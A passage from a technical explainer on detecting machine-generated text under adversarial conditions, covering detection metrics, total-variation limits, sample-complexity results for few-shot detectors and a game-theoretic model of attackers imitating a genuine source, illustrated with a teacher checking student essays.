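# Detecting machine-generated content when the attacker can query the generator freely and the detector has few examples

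## Who can query what: generator, detector and attacker

Detecting machine-generated content means deciding whether a text or an image came from a person or from a generative model, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Editors and teachers use programs for this, and mistakes can be serious. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that editors' tools wrongly flagged their work.

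*ARB*, a benchmark for text detectors (Perrone and Romano, 2026), separates passive detectors, which work from the finished text alone, from active methods, which need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. The main active method is the watermark, in which the operator makes the model's choice of words depend on a secret key and a matching test later checks for the statistical trace. Some passive detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, known as zero-shot detectors, compute statistics from an existing language model, such as how predictable each word is, and need little or no labelled data.

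Detection gets harder when the person who submits the text wants it to pass as genuine. This attacker can usually ask a generator for as many texts as they like, while the builder of the detector may have only a few dozen labelled examples. Whether this guarantees that the attacker wins depends on what each side has a lot of.

### A teacher, a student and a chatbot

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an early stress test of text detectors, sets out three roles. A generator produces text, a detector classifies text as human-written or machine-generated, and an attacker tampers with the text or the generator to make the detector misclassify it. The term "attacker" comes from computer security and covers people with modest aims.

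Suppose a teacher trains a classifier on 64 essays, 32 that her students wrote in class and 32 that she got from a chatbot. One of her students has the chatbot write his homework and wants it to pass as student writing. He is the attacker, the chatbot is the generator, the classifier is the detector, and the class's writing is the genuine source, which he wants to imitate. Researchers call each labelled example a "shot" and call training on so few examples "few-shot learning".

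Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, test their detector with 64 texts, 32 human and 32 machine, because they judge that a user could obtain that many in most practical situations. Wang and colleagues, by comparison, trained their own classifier on 8,000 texts.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" in this field can mean at least four things, and an argument that holds for one of them often fails for another.

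A generator query is one request that returns one output. The student can make hundreds in an evening, but he gets only text back. The attacker in *Stumbling Blocks* could likewise only write prompts and adjust sampling settings, because the best models of the time were closed. Several detectors in that study had more access to the generator than the attacker did. The statistical ones used the parameters of the model that had written the text, and the watermark test required control over the generation. The teacher has neither kind of access, but she can query the same chatbot as her student.

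**Samples of the genuine source.** Khan and Andrews require the human examples to come from the domain where the detector will be used, while the machine examples may come from any available model, even one the attacker does not use. The teacher is therefore short of human examples: she has the 32 essays her students wrote, and querying a chatbot can't add to them. She also can't simply use human writing from elsewhere. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a schoolchild in an examination, a novelist on a fifteenth revision and a scientist writing in a second language are not plausibly samples from one stable source. The student may be short of human examples too, since he has his own old essays and perhaps a few from friends.

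**Answers from the detector.** A detector query is one submission that returns a label or a score. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of answer from a watermark test: no answer, a yes-or-no verdict, a p-value (the chance that text without the watermark would score at least as high), and a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most providers keep their watermark detectors private. The student's position depends on whether he can also try the teacher's program at home.

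The **detector's internals** are its weights, architecture, training data and any secret key. An attacker may know a detection method in full without having access to the particular detector in use. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) studies a detector that identifies which of several generators made an image. The attacker knows the published method and can query every candidate generator, but gets no answers from the deployed detector and does not have its key. The attacker can train a surrogate detector as a substitute, but with the wrong key, the surrogate learns a different task from the real detector.

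### The REACT assumptions

Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) describe the unequal contest between attacker and detector most clearly in *Fight Poison with Poison*. They train a detector called REACT against an attacker that rewrites machine-generated text to look human. The attacker may use any publicly available language model, open or commercial, and may keep its earlier rewrites and the labels they received. It queries the detector once per rewrite and gets back only a label, human or machine, without a score. It cannot see the detector's weights or architecture.

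The detector has 32, 64, 128 or 256 labelled texts, counting human and machine texts together, plus the rewrites that the attacker produces during training. It has no direct access to a language model and no large outside corpus.

The detector learns indirectly from a language model's output, because whoever builds it also runs the attacker during training. Its classifier starts from RoBERTa-Base, which was already trained on a large body of text, so the 64 examples do not have to teach it English. Duan and colleagues assume unequal query access to the generator, but they give the attacker and the detector the same few-shot training set, so neither side has more genuine writing than the other.

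The table sets this attacker beside the others.

| Setting | Generator outputs | Genuine samples | Detector's answers | Detector's inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student against the teacher's classifier | As many as he likes | A few essays, his own and friends' | None before he hands in the essay | None |
| Duan and colleagues | Any public model | The few-shot training set | Label only | None |
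| Wang and colleagues | Prompts and sampling settings | Examples for some attacks | None | None |
| Milis and colleagues, public watermark test | Watermarked text | No part in the test | Verdict, p-value or token scores | Depends on how much of the key the provider publishes |
| Yao and Juarez, images | Every candidate generator | No part in the test | None | The method, without the key |

### Measuring a detector

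Most detectors give each text a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as flagged. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{genuine texts flagged}}{\text{all genuine texts}}, \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{\text{machine texts flagged}}{\text{all machine texts}}$$

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR), so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Researchers often report TPR at an FPR of 1%. *AEyeDE* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a false accusation is unacceptable in academic and forensic settings.

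AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-generated text as more machine-like than a random genuine one, and it summarises performance across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In an experiment in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions officers who tried to spot machine-written essays scored 0.70. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports a score below 0.5 for one off-the-shelf detector on Kazakh text. The detector scored 0.292 because it tended to rank human writing as more machine-like than machine writing, and it flagged 81.4% of human passages.

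A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most machine-generated text at a low false-positive rate (FPR). The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.919 but caught only 5.4% of machine texts at an FPR of 5%. An older off-the-shelf classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.880, but caught 81.2% at the same FPR. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In tests by Duan and colleagues, the zero-shot detector Binoculars classified about 87% of one essay collection correctly but caught only 0.5% of the machine-written essays at an FPR of 1%. For a teacher who cares about false accusations, the detection rate at a low FPR is the first figure to check.

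Attacks need a measure of their own. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{machine texts caught before the attack and missed after it}}{\text{machine texts caught before the attack}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 chatbot essays, but misses 20 of those 80 after they are rewritten. The ASR is 25%. The 20 essays it missed from the start don't count, so a detector that catches very little can still have a low ASR. For that reason, Duan and colleagues exclude from their ASR comparison any detector with an accuracy of 75% or less on unaltered text. They also calculate ASR at a fixed score threshold of 0.5, not at the threshold that yields a 1% FPR, so one cannot simply multiply their ASR by their TPR at 1% FPR. Milis and colleagues define ASR differently, as the share of all attacked texts that receive the wrong verdict.

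These figures depend on the generator and on what counts as machine-generated, as well as on the detector. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on unattacked text from ChatGPT and 0.430 on unattacked text from MPT, an older open model. In the benchmark by Perrone and Romano, at an FPR of 1%, Binoculars caught 93.5% of the texts that a model had written outright but 15.1% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. An essay that a student drafts and a chatbot polishes falls into the second group, and the school has to decide whether that is cheating.

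The FPR varies just as much with who wrote the text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran seven detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native writers and found FPRs from 0.2% to 100%. These dates make the FPR measurable because nearly every flag on writing from before ChatGPT is an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that commercial detectors whose vendors advertise an FPR below 1% flagged 9 to 15% of recent original abstracts, but some of those authors may have used a chatbot, so nobody can be sure how many of the flags were errors.

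The teacher therefore has to set her threshold on essays from her own class. This works with enough human text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, zero-shot detectors with thresholds set on human training passages kept their FPR between 0.6% and 1.4% on unseen human passages. But the teacher's 64 examples include only 32 genuine essays, which are too few to measure an FPR that low. A single false flag among them is already 3%, and a detector with a true FPR of 9% would flag none of them about one time in twenty.

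### What a flag is worth

FPR and TPR describe how a detector behaves when the origin of the text is known. The teacher instead needs to know how likely a flagged essay is to be machine-written, which also depends on how common machine-written essays are. Schnell works through this base-rate effect for a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The same arithmetic applies to a stricter detector with a TPR of 81% at an FPR of 1%, which is about REACT's average over four datasets and four training sizes. However, Duan and colleagues set the threshold for the 1% FPR using the test texts themselves, which no teacher could do.

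Suppose a school authority runs this detector on 10,000 essays, of which 10% are machine-written. The detector catches about 810 of the 1,000 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 genuine ones. Nine flags in ten are right. Now let only 1% be machine-written. The detector catches about 81 out of 100 and wrongly flags 99 out of 9,900, so that more than half of the flagged students are innocent. In general, if π is the share of machine-written essays,

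$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Real base rates change quickly. Isley and colleagues ran a commercial detector over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. By 2025, 56% of applicants were submitting at least one essay that it classed as primarily machine-written. Each applicant wrote five essays, so the share of essays was lower. In the example, if half of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, about 99% of the detector's flags would be correct.

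Evasion lowers the TPR in the same formula. If rewriting cut the TPR from 81% to 20% and left the FPR at 1%, the authority would get 20 correct flags and 99 false ones in the 1% case, so only about one flag in six would be right. The number of honest students flagged would stay the same, but a flag would be much weaker evidence against any student.

### Two quantities to keep apart

The student's apparent advantage combines the benefit of unlimited generator queries with the weakness of a detector that has few examples, and a single experiment can easily confuse the two. One experiment can measure the benefit of queries by comparing how likely the student is to get an essay through after ten queries and after a thousand, with the teacher's detector fixed and the student given no more of his classmates' writing and no answers from the detector. A second experiment can measure the effect of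 few examples by keeping the student's behaviour fixed and comparing how many chatbot essays the teacher catches, at the same FPR, with 64 labelled essays and with 6,400. One effect could be much larger than the other. If the student's success came almost entirely from the teacher's shortage of examples, rationing the chatbot would do little and collecting more classroom essays would do a lot.

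## How many samples detection needs

Whether having more than 64 essays would help the teacher depends on how much her students' writing differs from the chatbot's. Statisticians can express this difference as a single number. Its role is easiest to see with a detector that knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. The case is harder when the detector has to learn those probabilities from examples.

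### A detector that knows both distributions

Call the distribution of genuine texts H and the distribution of machine-generated texts M. The total variation distance between them, or TV, is

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_A \, |M(A) - H(A)|$$

where A can be any set of texts, M(A) is the share of machine texts that fall in it, and H(A) is the share of genuine ones. A TV of 0 means that the two sources are identical. A TV of 1 means that no text could come from both.

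The texts that a fixed-threshold detector flags form one such set A. M(A) is the detector's TPR and H(A) is its FPR, so the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the FPR is 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machine texts.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is also the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. At every FPR x, the TPR is at most x + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area is therefore at most

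$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.1 this gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) expresses the limit as the lowest possible error rate, which is ½(1 − TV) on an even mix of genuine and machine texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest possible error on an even mix |
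|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

The true positive rate is the hardest target to meet. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a plagiarism detector meant to catch 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% needs a total variation distance of at least 0.89 between human and machine text, so the two distributions can overlap very little.

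The AUROC formula gives an upper bound, which the best detector often doesn't reach. It reaches the bound only when a fraction TV of machine texts are ones no human would write, an equal fraction of human texts are ones the machine would never write, and the remaining texts from both sources follow the same distribution. The best detector's AUROC is always at least ½ + TV/2, so at a TV of 0.1 it is between 0.55 and 0.595.

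The same inequalities also give a lower bound on TV from a detector's performance. A detector that catches 81% of machine texts at an FPR of 1% can exist only if TV is at least 0.80. *Attacking Only Half the Data* measured an AUROC of 1.000 for Binoculars on ChatGPT text, which implies, sampling error aside, a TV of about 0.97 or more between the ChatGPT texts and the human texts in that test.

### Whether the distance is shrinking

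The bound makes detection hopeless only if TV becomes small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve, and they support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks of increasing size on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a smaller TV from the source. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the kind of web text it had learned from. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. TV again fell as the model grew.

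This is weak evidence about current chatbots. Merging thousands of words into five groups can only hide differences between texts, so the true distances may be much larger. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict web text, whereas companies train chatbots further to give helpful answers. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a model that helps people write better may have a distribution that is better than the human one and therefore different from it.

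*Uncertainty in Authorship* argues from the training objective that model text will converge on human text. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training a model to predict human text reduces KL, so the paper treats detection as possible only until the model is close enough. But to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, KL must be at most 0.02 for the whole text. KL adds up from token to token, so in a text of 300 tokens that leaves less than 0.0001 per token. TV might still be small at a larger KL, but the inequality would not guarantee it. The paper also concludes that perfect detection is impossible, which is true whenever TV is below 1. At a TV of 0.98, however, the smallest possible error is 1%, which most teachers would accept.

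The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text depends on which texts are compared. The bound holds for any two distributions, so H can be the writing of one class or one person, and M can be whatever text the attacker finally submits. A watermark raises TV, but if the attacker rewrites the watermarked text with another model, the relevant TV is between the rewrites and genuine human writing.

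### Judging many texts together

Chakraborty and colleagues answered the impossibility argument by considering detection from many samples instead of one. For example, someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts and needs only one verdict for the whole account.

Suppose a rule flags 30% of genuine posts and 40% of machine posts, a difference of 10 percentage points, which is the largest any rule can achieve at a TV of 0.1. The rule is nearly useless on a single post. Over 100 posts, it flags about 30 if the account is human and about 40 if it is a bot, so a threshold of 35 gives the wrong answer about 15% of the time. Over 400 posts, the expected counts are 120 and 160, and a threshold of 140 is wrong about 2% of the time. The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of posts, but the random variation grows only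 with the square root of that number. Halving TV therefore requires four times as many posts for the same error rate.

In formal terms, the detector now compares the joint distributions of m texts, written M^⊗m and H^⊗m. The TV between these never falls as m grows, and it tends to 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M^{\otimes m}, H^{\otimes m}) = 1 - e^{-m I_c + o(m)}$$

Here I_c is the Chernoff information, a positive number for any two different distributions. The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues supposes that the texts are independent draws from a single distribution, either M or H, and that TV(M,H) = ε > 0. To achieve an AUROC of a, for any a from 0.5 up to but not including 1, the best possible detector then requires

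$$m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-a}\right)$$

texts, where Ω means "at least of this order". The wording makes this a requirement, but the proof shows that the number is enough. It uses the counting argument above, with a general bound on how far a count can stray from its average. For an AUROC of 0.95 at a TV of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives about 370 texts. That figure relies on the best detector always reaching the AUROC ceiling, which it does not. With the guaranteed minimum of ½ + TV/2 in place of the ceiling, the figure rises to about 600, but the order of magnitude is still 1/ε².

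Far fewer texts are enough when some machine texts contain something that no human would write. If one in ten does, 30 machine texts have a 96% chance of including at least one. The number needed then grows with 1/TV instead of 1/TV².

### Texts that depend on one another

Independence is a strong assumption. Ten posts about the same football match share their vocabulary and perhaps a joke, so they carry less information than ten posts on different subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. They divide the texts into groups that are independent of one another, and let texts within a group depend on the earlier ones with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. Group j has c_j texts and strength ρ_j. With B for the number of texts in the independent case and D = Σ(c_j − 1)ρ_j for the total dependence, the requirement becomes

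$$m = \Omega\!\left(B + \frac{D}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{B \cdot \frac{D}{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

If ρ is zero everywhere, this is the earlier theorem. Otherwise D usually grows as texts are added, and the number of texts required may grow as fast as the number collected. The proof works only if D/m, the dependence per text, is below ε/2. With groups of ten texts and ρ = 0.2, D/m is 0.18, but a TV of 0.1 requires it to be below 0.05. The theorem then guarantees nothing, however many texts there are. A detector could still use one text from each group, which would make the sample size the number of independent groups.

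The experiments in the same paper broadly support this, with some reservations. Chakraborty and colleagues took 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages and had language models continue the opening of each. The AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the text got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages at once instead of one. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise it only to about 0.81. Some of the gain may come from having more training examples, since each passage can enter many pairs.

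They also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from the frequencies of word sequences, and the estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. The higher figure is weak evidence that machine text can be detected, because almost every six-word sequence in a few hundred passages occurs only once, so two samples of human text would also look very different by this measure.

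In their survey of the debate, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note that how much text one source provides depends on the application. A bot account may supply thousands of posts, while a student hands in perhaps ten essays a year and may have written half of them himself.

### When the detector has only examples

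So far we have assumed that the detector knows M and H exactly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that the 1/TV² result depends on this assumption. The teacher knows neither distribution, so she has to use some essays from each source to work out how the two differ.

Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, analyse the general form of this problem. Their motivating example is particle physics, where researchers can simulate an experiment with and without a new particle but can't calculate the probability of a given result under either theory, so they compare real data with both sets of simulations. In detection terms, the detector has n labelled samples of each class and a batch of m unlabelled items that all come from the same source. The distributions of the two classes are unknown, but they belong to a known family and are at least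 ε apart in TV.

For several families of distributions, a test with a small fixed error rate exists if and only if, up to constant factors,

$$m \gtrsim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n \gtrsim n_{\mathrm{GoF}}, \qquad m\,n \gtrsim n_{\mathrm{GoF}}^2$$

n_GoF comes from a simpler problem, goodness-of-fit testing, in which the tester knows one distribution exactly, has samples from another, and must decide whether the two are the same or at least ε apart. It is the smallest number of samples that lets some test do this for every distribution in the family with an error probability of at most one third in each case.

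n_GoF depends on how many ways the distributions could differ. If every text falls into one of k categories, none much more common than the average, n_GoF is of the order √k/ε². With 100 categories and ε = 0.1, this gives 10/0.01 = 1,000. For smooth distributions over several continuous measurements, such as sentence length or word rarity, n_GoF grows very quickly with the number of measurements. If the density is only smooth enough to have a bounded slope, and ε is again 0.1, two measurements need about 1,000 samples and ten need about 10 million.

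The batch needs about 1/ε² items because even a detector with perfect knowledge needs that many in most cases. The detector also needs at least n_GoF labelled samples because, even with an endless batch, it would learn only the exact distribution of the batch's source. It would still have to decide whether the labelled samples match that distribution, which is goodness-of-fit testing.

The condition on the product means that a larger batch can make up for a smaller labelled set. The test that achieves this trade-off compares each item in the batch with every labelled example and counts a match when the two fall into the same category. After a correction for how often each labelled set matches itself, a machine-written batch will match the machine examples slightly more often than the genuine ones, so the test subtracts one count from the other. It makes n × m comparisons with each class,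 so the evidence grows with the product.

### A worked example

Ignoring constant factors, if ε = 0.1 and n_GoF = 1,000, the batch must contain at least 100 items and each class needs at least 1,000 labelled samples. The batch size multiplied by the number of labelled samples per class must also be at least 1,000,000.

| Items to judge (m) | Labelled samples per class (n) | What sets the number |
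|---|---|---|
| 50 | No number is enough | Batch too small |
| 100 | 10,000 | Product |
| 250 | 4,000 | Product |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Product and minimum for n |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Minimum for n |

With the smallest possible batch, the detector needs 10,000 labelled samples per class, about as many as it would need to estimate both distributions to within 0.1. The numbers are close because, as Gerber and Polyanskiy show, a detector that uses the smallest possible batch must, in the worst case, have enough examples to learn the distributions themselves.

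With 1,000 items, the test can distinguish sources that are much closer together. An estimate of either distribution from 1,000 samples spread evenly over 100 categories is typically off by about 0.13 in total variation distance, which is more than the distance between the two sources. The test still works because its two comparisons share the random error from the batch, and subtracting one from the other removes that error.

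At this distance, the teacher's 32 essays per class are too few for any batch size, because the minimum is 1,000. Below that minimum, even the batch of about 31,000 items that the product rule alone gives cannot compensate. She could not judge a single essay on its own even with perfect knowledge.

The theorem uses the same n for both classes, but the teacher can get as many chatbot essays as she likes. A 1989 test by the information theorist Michael Gutman, which Gerber and Polyanskiy discuss, compares the batch with only one of the labelled sets. In the example, about 1,000 chatbot essays and a batch of about 1,000 items would be enough to test whether the batch came from that chatbot, without any genuine essays. This helps with her shortage of genuine essays only if one source supplies all 1,000 items in the batch, and a negative result would rule out only that chatbot, used in that particular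 way.

She also can't enlarge the batch by pooling the whole class, because a class may contain both honest students and chatbot users. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to such mixed batches. To decide whether a batch is entirely genuine or contains at least a share π of machine items, the detector needs on the order of 1/(επ)² items. With ε = 0.1 and π = 10%, this is about 10,000 essays, and about 10,000 labelled samples per class are enough. A positive result would show only that some of the essays are machine-written, not which ones.

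### Why the worst case matters

These numbers are worst-case guarantees. The test has to work for every pair of distributions in the family that are at least ε apart, including pairs whose difference is spread thinly over all categories in a pattern not known in advance.

Suppose the 100 categories are numbered, and the odd ones together hold 55% of genuine texts and 45% of machine texts. The TV is 0.1. Without prior information about which categories differ, a detector needs about 1,000 labelled samples per class (√100/0.01). If its designer knows in advance that only the split between odd and even matters, the detector can use two categories instead of 100 and needs about 140 (√2/0.01). If the designer also knows which source produces more texts in the odd categories, the detector needs no labelled samples, only a batch of about 100 items.

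Real detectors usually have some of this knowledge because they start from models pretrained on large amounts of text. The theorem shows that examples alone aren't enough for a detector like REACT when the sources are close and the difference could be anywhere. It doesn't show that 32 examples per class are too few when combined with pretraining.

A large distance also reduces the number of samples needed. With 100 categories and a TV of 0.9, n_GoF falls to about 12, so 32 examples per class are above the minimum. Under the product rule, a detector with 32 examples per class then needs a batch of about five items, and it would need about 150 examples per class to judge a single item. These figures are rough because the unknown constants matter a great deal at numbers this small, but they help explain how few-shot detectors can do well on unaltered chatbot text and still have trouble with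 text closer to human writing.

### The trade-off in real images

A worst-case trade-off might never appear in practice, since real data need not resemble the distributions in the proof. Gerber and colleagues tested this on images, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the genuine source and DDPM, an early diffusion model, as the generator. Because a batch of purely generated images can be too easy to tell from a batch of photographs, they made the second source a mixture of one-third generated images and two-thirds photographs. The TV between the sources is then at most one third, so by the bound above no detector could exceed an AUROC of 0.78 on a single image.

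The detector had to decide whether a batch of m images was pure or mixed. Where the counting test looked for exact matches, this one used a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. A neural network learned the kernel from part of the labelled images. With 1,920 training images per class, this test outperformed the alternatives, including tests that ran an ordinary classifier on each image and combined the results.

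Gerber and colleagues varied both n and m and plotted the combinations that gave the same error rate. In places the curves sloped, which means that a larger batch made up for fewer labelled images. If n and m only had to pass separate minimums, the curves would run parallel to the axes. They were also lopsided, as the theory predicts, because labelled and unlabelled images were not interchangeable. The same pattern appeared in simulated data from the search for the Higgs boson. The theorem for kernel tests assumes a kernel chosen in advance, so it doesn't strictly cover one learned from the data, but the plots are independent evidence of the trade-off. They don't cover the teacher's situation, though, since 1,920 images per class is sixty times what she has.

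All of these results assume that the two distributions are fixed, but an attacker tries to move M towards H. In the example with 100 categories, halving the TV from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the smallest workable batch from 100 items to 400, and the labelled samples needed at that batch size from 10,000 per class to 40,000. To reduce the TV, the attacker needs to know what genuine writing looks like, and he may not be able to learn that from the chatbot.

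## What the attacker must know about the genuine source

To imitate a source, an attacker needs samples of it, and whoever builds the detector needs samples too. Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks*, treated this as a game and worked out who wins for given numbers of samples. Their example is a face-recognition system. A woman registers with k photographs of herself, and anyone who later claims to be her must present n photographs. An impostor has obtained m photographs of her and generates the n that he presents. (The number of items to judge is n here, where Gerber and Polyanskiy call it m.)

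In the classroom, k is the number of genuine essays the teacher has, m is the number of genuine essays the student has, and n is the number of pieces the student hands in before the teacher decides.

### The authentication game

The source comes at random from a population that both players know, such as all faces or all school classes. The detector's rule for accepting a batch may use its own k samples, which the attacker can't see. The attacker knows the rule and may use any method he likes, with no limit on computing power, to turn his m samples into n fakes. Half of the batches are genuine, and the payoff is the detector's expected accuracy:

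$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{genuine}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{fake})$$

The detector tries to make V large and the attacker tries to make it small. Mor and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other. The detector asks which is more likely, given its k samples: that the genuine source produced this batch, or that the attacker's method did. The attacker picks the method that brings those two distributions as close together as possible. By the same reasoning that gives a lowest error of ½(1 − TV), the value of the game is

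$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\text{genuine batch},\ \text{fake batch})\big]$$

where both distributions are conditional on the detector's k samples, and the average runs over those samples.

Because this is an equilibrium, the detector does no worse if the attacker knows its rule. But if he knew its samples, he would have as much information about the source as the detector has, and he could produce exactly the kind of batch that this information predicts from the genuine source. The TV would then be zero and the accuracy 0.5, however large n is. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker and the detector share one few-shot training set. By this argument, an ideal attacker could reduce their detector to guessing, so its success depends on the attacker being less than ideal. A teacher who collects classroom essays as training data therefore has a reason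 to keep them private.

### Replaying real samples

If n ≤ m, the attacker can present n of his m genuine samples instead of generating anything. They come from the right source and are independent of the detector's samples, so even a detector with perfect knowledge of the source can only guess, and V is 0.5. When the detector judges a single item, the attacker needs only one genuine sample.

A student can carry out a replay attack by handing in a friend's old essay. Teachers have defences against this that the game leaves out. The game treats all samples from a source as interchangeable, but a teacher sets a topic and won't accept an old essay on a different one. The teacher may also have read the old essay before, whereas the detector in the game has no access to the attacker's samples.

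Language models asked to imitate an author sometimes copy parts of the source text. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that one model reused many sentences and phrases from the texts it had been given. The paper therefore recommends checking for overlapping content as well as measuring style, since copied sentences can make an imitation look better than it is.

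### A Gaussian example

When n is larger than m, the attacker has to invent something. Mor and colleagues solve this case exactly for sources that follow a bell curve. Suppose each item consists of d independent measurements, each varying around the source's own average with a variance of 1. Both players know this variance but start with no information about the averages.

The attacker generates n random points with the right amount of scatter, then shifts them all by the same amount so that their average equals the average of his m genuine samples. Because he knows the distribution of the scatter and reproduces it perfectly, only the average can reveal that the points are fake. Shifting the points together works better than the more obvious method of drawing each fake independently around the average of his samples, because the average of the independent fakes would miss that target slightly,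 adding a second error to the one already in his samples' average.

The detector computes the squared distance S between the average of the batch and the average of its own k samples. Averages of more samples lie closer to the truth. In each dimension, the average of n genuine items misses the source's true average with a variance of 1/n, and the detector's own average misses it with a variance of 1/k. The difference between the two averages therefore has a variance of

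$$v_0 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{k} \ \text{ for a genuine batch}, \qquad v_1 = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{k} \ \text{ for a fake one.}$$

The second variance contains 1/m because the average of the fake batch is just the average of m genuine samples. Since m is smaller than n, fake batches tend to lie further away. Over d dimensions, S has an average of d times the variance and a standard deviation of √(2d) times the variance. The detector accepts the batch if S is below the point at which both explanations are equally likely:

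$$t = d\,\frac{v_0 v_1}{v_1 - v_0}\,\ln\frac{v_1}{v_0}, \qquad V = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F_d\!\left(\tfrac{t}{v_0}\right) - F_d\!\left(\tfrac{t}{v_1}\right)\right]$$

Here F_d is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which describes a sum of d squared standard normal variables.

When m = 10, n = 100, k = 10 and d = 100, v₀ is 0.11 and v₁ is 0.20. S then averages about 11 for genuine batches, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and about 20 for fake ones, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A threshold of 14.6 separates them with an accuracy of 0.98.

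If the detector has only k = 5 samples, half as many as the attacker, the variances rise to 0.21 for genuine batches and 0.30 for fake ones, and S is about 21 and 30 respectively. The two distributions of S overlap more, but the accuracy is still 0.90. The detector can succeed with fewer samples than the attacker because its own error, 1/k, adds equally to both distances. This error makes S noisier, but much of the noise averages out over 100 dimensions. In one dimension it can't average out, and the accuracy falls to 0.57 even with k = 10.

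| Dimensions (d) | Attacker's samples (m) | Detector's samples (k) | Items to present (n) | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.98 | 97% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.74 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.57 | 6% |

The last column uses a stricter threshold. Mor and colleagues prove that matching the average is the attacker's best response to any threshold on S, so he has no reason to change his method. At an FPR of 1%, a detector with five fewer samples misses 38% of fake batches instead of 3%, a far larger increase than one would expect from the fall in accuracy.

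The detector can also ask for more items. In the first row, asking for 100 items instead of 15 turns a poor test into a good one. Only the ratios between m, n and k matter, so multiplying all three by ten changes nothing.

Much here depends on the number of dimensions, and real writing may not have 100 of them. If 200 measurements of an essay mostly rise and fall together, they may amount to only a handful of independent ones. The attacker also has to be ignorant of the source in all 100 dimensions.

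### How far real samples stretch

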